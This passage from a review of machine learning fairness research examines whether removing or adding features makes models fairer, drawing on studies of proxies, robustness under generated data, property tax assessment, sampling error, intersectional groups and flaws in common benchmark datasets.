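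Ceccon and colleagues found a clearer benefit on Adult when they treated marital status as the protected attribute, which the other features predicted almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). Removing the feature most correlated with marital status sharply reduced the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates. They repeated the test on US census data about employment, with race as the protected attribute. Proxies for race were weak (AUC 0.68), the original gap in true positive rates was only 0.05, and removing the strongest proxy hardly changed it. They plot only the two fairness measures for this test, so the loss of accuracy is unclear.

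An organisation might instead try to collect more records from the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting members of that group from the training data while keeping them in the test data. Even deleting all of them had little effect on most datasets. The clearest exception among the tabular datasets was Adult, where training without women raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.08 to 0.21. When they first corrupted a fifth of the group's favourable outcomes, leaving the group out of training often narrowed the gap slightly, though many of these differences were within the noise. They therefore recommend saving scarce records with protected attributes for testing rather than training. A team that selects features by group would have to divide those records between selection and testing.

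### When the data change slightly

A selection that works on one dataset may fail on a similar one. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* tests this for dropping the protected attribute and for three selectors from scikit-learn, a popular software library:

- SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of the features most strongly linked to the outcome, in this case at least half of them.
- SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link to the outcome is significant at the 5% level.
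- SelectPercentile keeps the top 10%, which is only one or two features in these datasets.

None of the three considers fairness or needs the protected attribute to select features. The test works as follows:

1. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the original data. The data usually can't settle the direction of every arrow. On Adult, for example, an arrow from sex to occupation fits as well as one from occupation to sex.
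2. The researchers estimate the strength of each arrow and generate new datasets from the possible graphs. They reject artificial records that look too unlike the originals.
3. They train models with and without the selection step, and search for two similar datasets in which the step has opposite effects on fairness.

The researchers also repeated the test with a higher share of favourable outcomes, as might happen when incomes rise. The table gives the changes in the true positive rate gap for logistic regression after this shift. A positive number means the step made the model less fair.

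| Data | Protected attribute dropped | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.26 to +0.24 | −0.27 to +0.06 | −0.01 to +0.02 | −0.33 to +0.40 |
| COMPAS | −0.02 to +0.09 | −0.01 to +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.08 | −0.04 to +0.06 |
| Bank marketing | −0.06 to +0.12 | −0.12 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.28 to +0.41 |
| Law school | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
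| School pupils | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| Heart disease | −0.02 to +0.16 | −0.06 to +0.16 | −0.01 to +0.12 | +0.01 to +0.26 |

On the six original datasets, the three selectors changed the gap by at most 0.05, and dropping the protected attribute narrowed it on five. An analyst who tested only those datasets would have concluded that using the selectors and dropping the attribute were both reasonably safe.

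The paper rates SelectFpr as the most robust selector, but its advantage probably has little to do with fairness. With tens of thousands of records, almost any link to the outcome is statistically significant, so SelectFpr removes very few features. SelectPercentile removes nearly all of them, which would explain the large swings in its results.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The search looks for extreme cases, so the table doesn't show typical effects. The generated data come from simple linear models that assume no hidden causes. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent for the tests without a shift. According to the text, dropping sex from Adult narrowed the gap by 0.13 in one generated dataset and widened it by 0.09 in another, but the table for logistic regression lists reductions of 0.01 and 0.47.

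### Whether more features improve both accuracy and fairness

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that extending the feature set, the opposite of feature selection, improved fairness by an average of 38% and also raised accuracy. Adding training records didn't improve fairness, and when there were too few features, models trained on more records were less fair.

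This doesn't hold for every feature or dataset. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* removed up to three features at random from data generated to resemble Adult. In one version, removing weekly hours and marital status widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.15, while removing education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. In a second version, generated from an equally plausible causal graph, every removal narrowed the gap.

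The largest study of the question concerns property tax. US counties estimate the value of each home and tax it in proportion. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of counties. They consider a model unfair if it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones, because owners of cheap homes then pay a higher tax rate. One of their measures is the price-related differential:

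$$\text{PRD} = \frac{\text{average of } (\text{assessed value}/\text{sale price})}{\text{total assessed value}/\text{total sale price}}$$

Suppose a county has two homes, which sell for \$100,000 and \$300,000, and assesses them at \$120,000 and \$270,000. The ratios of assessed value to price are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The total assessed value is 97.5% of the total price, so the price-related differential (PRD) is 1.05 / 0.975, or about 1.08. A PRD above 1.03 counts as unfair to owners of cheap homes.

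For each of 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues trained one model on three features of the home and another on up to 12 more. Both models also used the date of sale, and both were tested on data from the most recent year. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a second test, they added neighbourhood census data, such as income and education, to counties' existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

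The reason is that a model with little information predicts values close to the average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Extra features spread the predictions out. Smith and colleagues derive a formula for how fairness changes between two models. On a logarithmic scale, if the two have the same average error, the change in fairness is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{variance of assessments} - \Delta\,\text{mean squared error}\right)$$

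Fairness therefore improves whenever errors shrink and assessments become more varied. It can fall if assessments become more accurate but much less varied. Correcting only some errors can also reduce fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals make assessments more accurate, but mostly reduce the taxes of wealthier people.

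This is strong evidence against discarding features by default, but it doesn't transfer directly to lending, because a perfectly accurate property assessment is perfectly fair by this definition, while a perfectly accurate loan model violates demographic parity if groups repay at different rates. Most counties also showed no significant change in both measures. Smith and colleagues lacked data on individual owners' race and found only that census features tended to lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black.

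### Sampling error with 100 people per group

Many reported improvements are too small to distinguish from chance. If a model approves a share $p_A$ of the $n_A$ people from group A in the test data, and likewise for B, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

With 100 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is $\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.0025} = 0.071$. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.14, so a measured gap of 0.10 is compatible with no true gap and with a true gap of 0.24.

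Papers usually report the gap between groups without its sign, so chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. Even a perfectly fair model therefore appears to have a gap.

| People per group | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Average measured gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
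| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because only the decisions that change affect the result. If removing a feature changes the decision for 10% of people, the standard error of the change in the gap is at most about 0.045 with 100 people per group. A fall in the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 could still easily be due to chance.

Equalized odds is harder to measure because each error rate uses only part of a group. Ceccon and colleagues tested models on 100 customers, a tenth of German Credit. About 19 of them would be 25 or younger, and about 11 of those would be good risks. Over ten repetitions, the gap in true positive rates averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

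### Choosing the best result

A search through many feature subsets can select one that looks fair only by chance. Suppose 20 subsets all have a true gap of 0.10, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 people per group. There is an 83% chance that at least one will have a measured gap below 0.02. Testing every subset on the same people lowers that chance, because the subsets' errors are then correlated, but a search may try thousands of subsets, which raises it.

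Comparative studies can have a similar problem. For each winning model, Jones and colleagues report the results from the repetition with the highest accuracy on the test data. On German Credit, with five repetitions and 500 test customers in each, this probably raises the reported accuracy by one or two percentage points. They chose the ordinary models' results the same way, so some of the error cancels out, but the rest could matter when fairness reportedly lowers accuracy by only two to four points.

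The selected features may also change from run to run. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) studied software that automatically chooses data preparation steps and models. It collected 150 final solutions for each dataset, with and without fairness as an objective. With fairness included, the software more often removed both records and features, and its choice of features varied more. The fairest solutions always predicted poorly. A lender would struggle to justify its list of permitted features to a regulator if the list depended on the random seed, even if every version performed equally well.

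### Different measures and different versions of the data

Two papers can reach different conclusions about the fairness of the same decisions if they use different measures. A lender that approves 60% of one group and 48% of another just meets Jones and colleagues' minimum ratio of 0.8, with a demographic parity difference of 0.12. A lender that approves 10% and 5% has a smaller difference, 0.05, but a ratio of 0.5. *Fair Enough* (2021) counts 16 fairness measures in Fairlearn and 45 in IBM's toolkit, and finds no principled argument in the literature for which ones a paper must report. Researchers can therefore choose a measure on which their method does well.

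Studies that name the same dataset may not use the same data either, so removing "half the features" can mean something different in each study. Khodadadian and colleagues used five features from COMPAS, while Matakos and colleagues had 189 columns. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* uses ten features from Adult instead of the usual 14.

### Race and sex together

Most tests consider one protected attribute at a time, which can hide unfairness completely. Suppose a model approves 60% of Black men, 40% of Black women, 40% of white men and 60% of white women, and the four groups are equally large. It approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so both parity differences are zero, but Black women are approved 20 percentage points less often than Black men.

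*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 fairness methods on such combined groups. None of them is a feature selection method, but the results are a reason for caution about any method tested mainly by its developers. On artificial data with the kinds of bias they were designed to correct, the methods reduced the equalized odds difference by 0.018 on average. The researchers then predicted strokes among patients with an irregular heartbeat, using 8,777 patients to develop the models and 2,383 from other states to test them. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the equalized odds difference, and on average it rose by 0.072.

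Part of that increase may be noise. One model had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the largest possible, before any fairness method was applied. With several hundred patients in each group, that is hard to explain unless very few patients in some group counted towards the rate. Combined groups are smaller than the groups they come from, and the usual measure compares the highest rate with the lowest. If four groups of 50 people each had a true approval rate of 50%, the measured gap would still average about 0.15.

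### Problems with Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Much of the evidence rests on these three datasets, and each has a serious weakness.

German Credit is more than 50 years old and has only 1,000 records. The usual version also contains coding errors, which the statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected in a version published in 2019. The corrected version shows that the category most researchers read as "women" also includes single men. Results for sex on this dataset, including several in earlier sections, are therefore unreliable. This error doesn't affect results for age.

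COMPAS records rearrests rather than crimes, and Ceccon and colleagues note that crime data are biased against Black Americans because policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods. A smaller gap in error rates on COMPAS may therefore only mean that a model predicts rearrests equally well for both races.

The Adult dataset dates from 1994. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000, which no organisation has to decide, and the threshold is arbitrary. Ding and colleagues (2021) showed that changing the threshold changes both the measured unfairness and the apparent benefit of fairness methods.

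Folktables, created to replace the Adult dataset, provides more recent US census data for every state and several years, with a choice of outcomes such as income and employment. Researchers can therefore train a model in one state or year and test it in another, with far more people per group. Ceccon and colleagues, who found weak proxies in the Folktables employment data, recommend testing fairness methods on a mix of datasets, some with strong proxies and some with weak ones, because a method that removes proxies will look good on Adult but useless on data with few proxies.

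Folktables solves the problems of age and size, but it records facts about people rather than decisions about them. Other public datasets don't fill the gap. Le Quy and colleagues describe 15. Eight come from the United States, only one concerns healthcare, and none was collected after 2014. They call for new benchmarks from more fields, including recruitment and healthcare. The school dataset used in *ABCFair* addresses a different weakness by including unbiased outcomes as well as biased ones.
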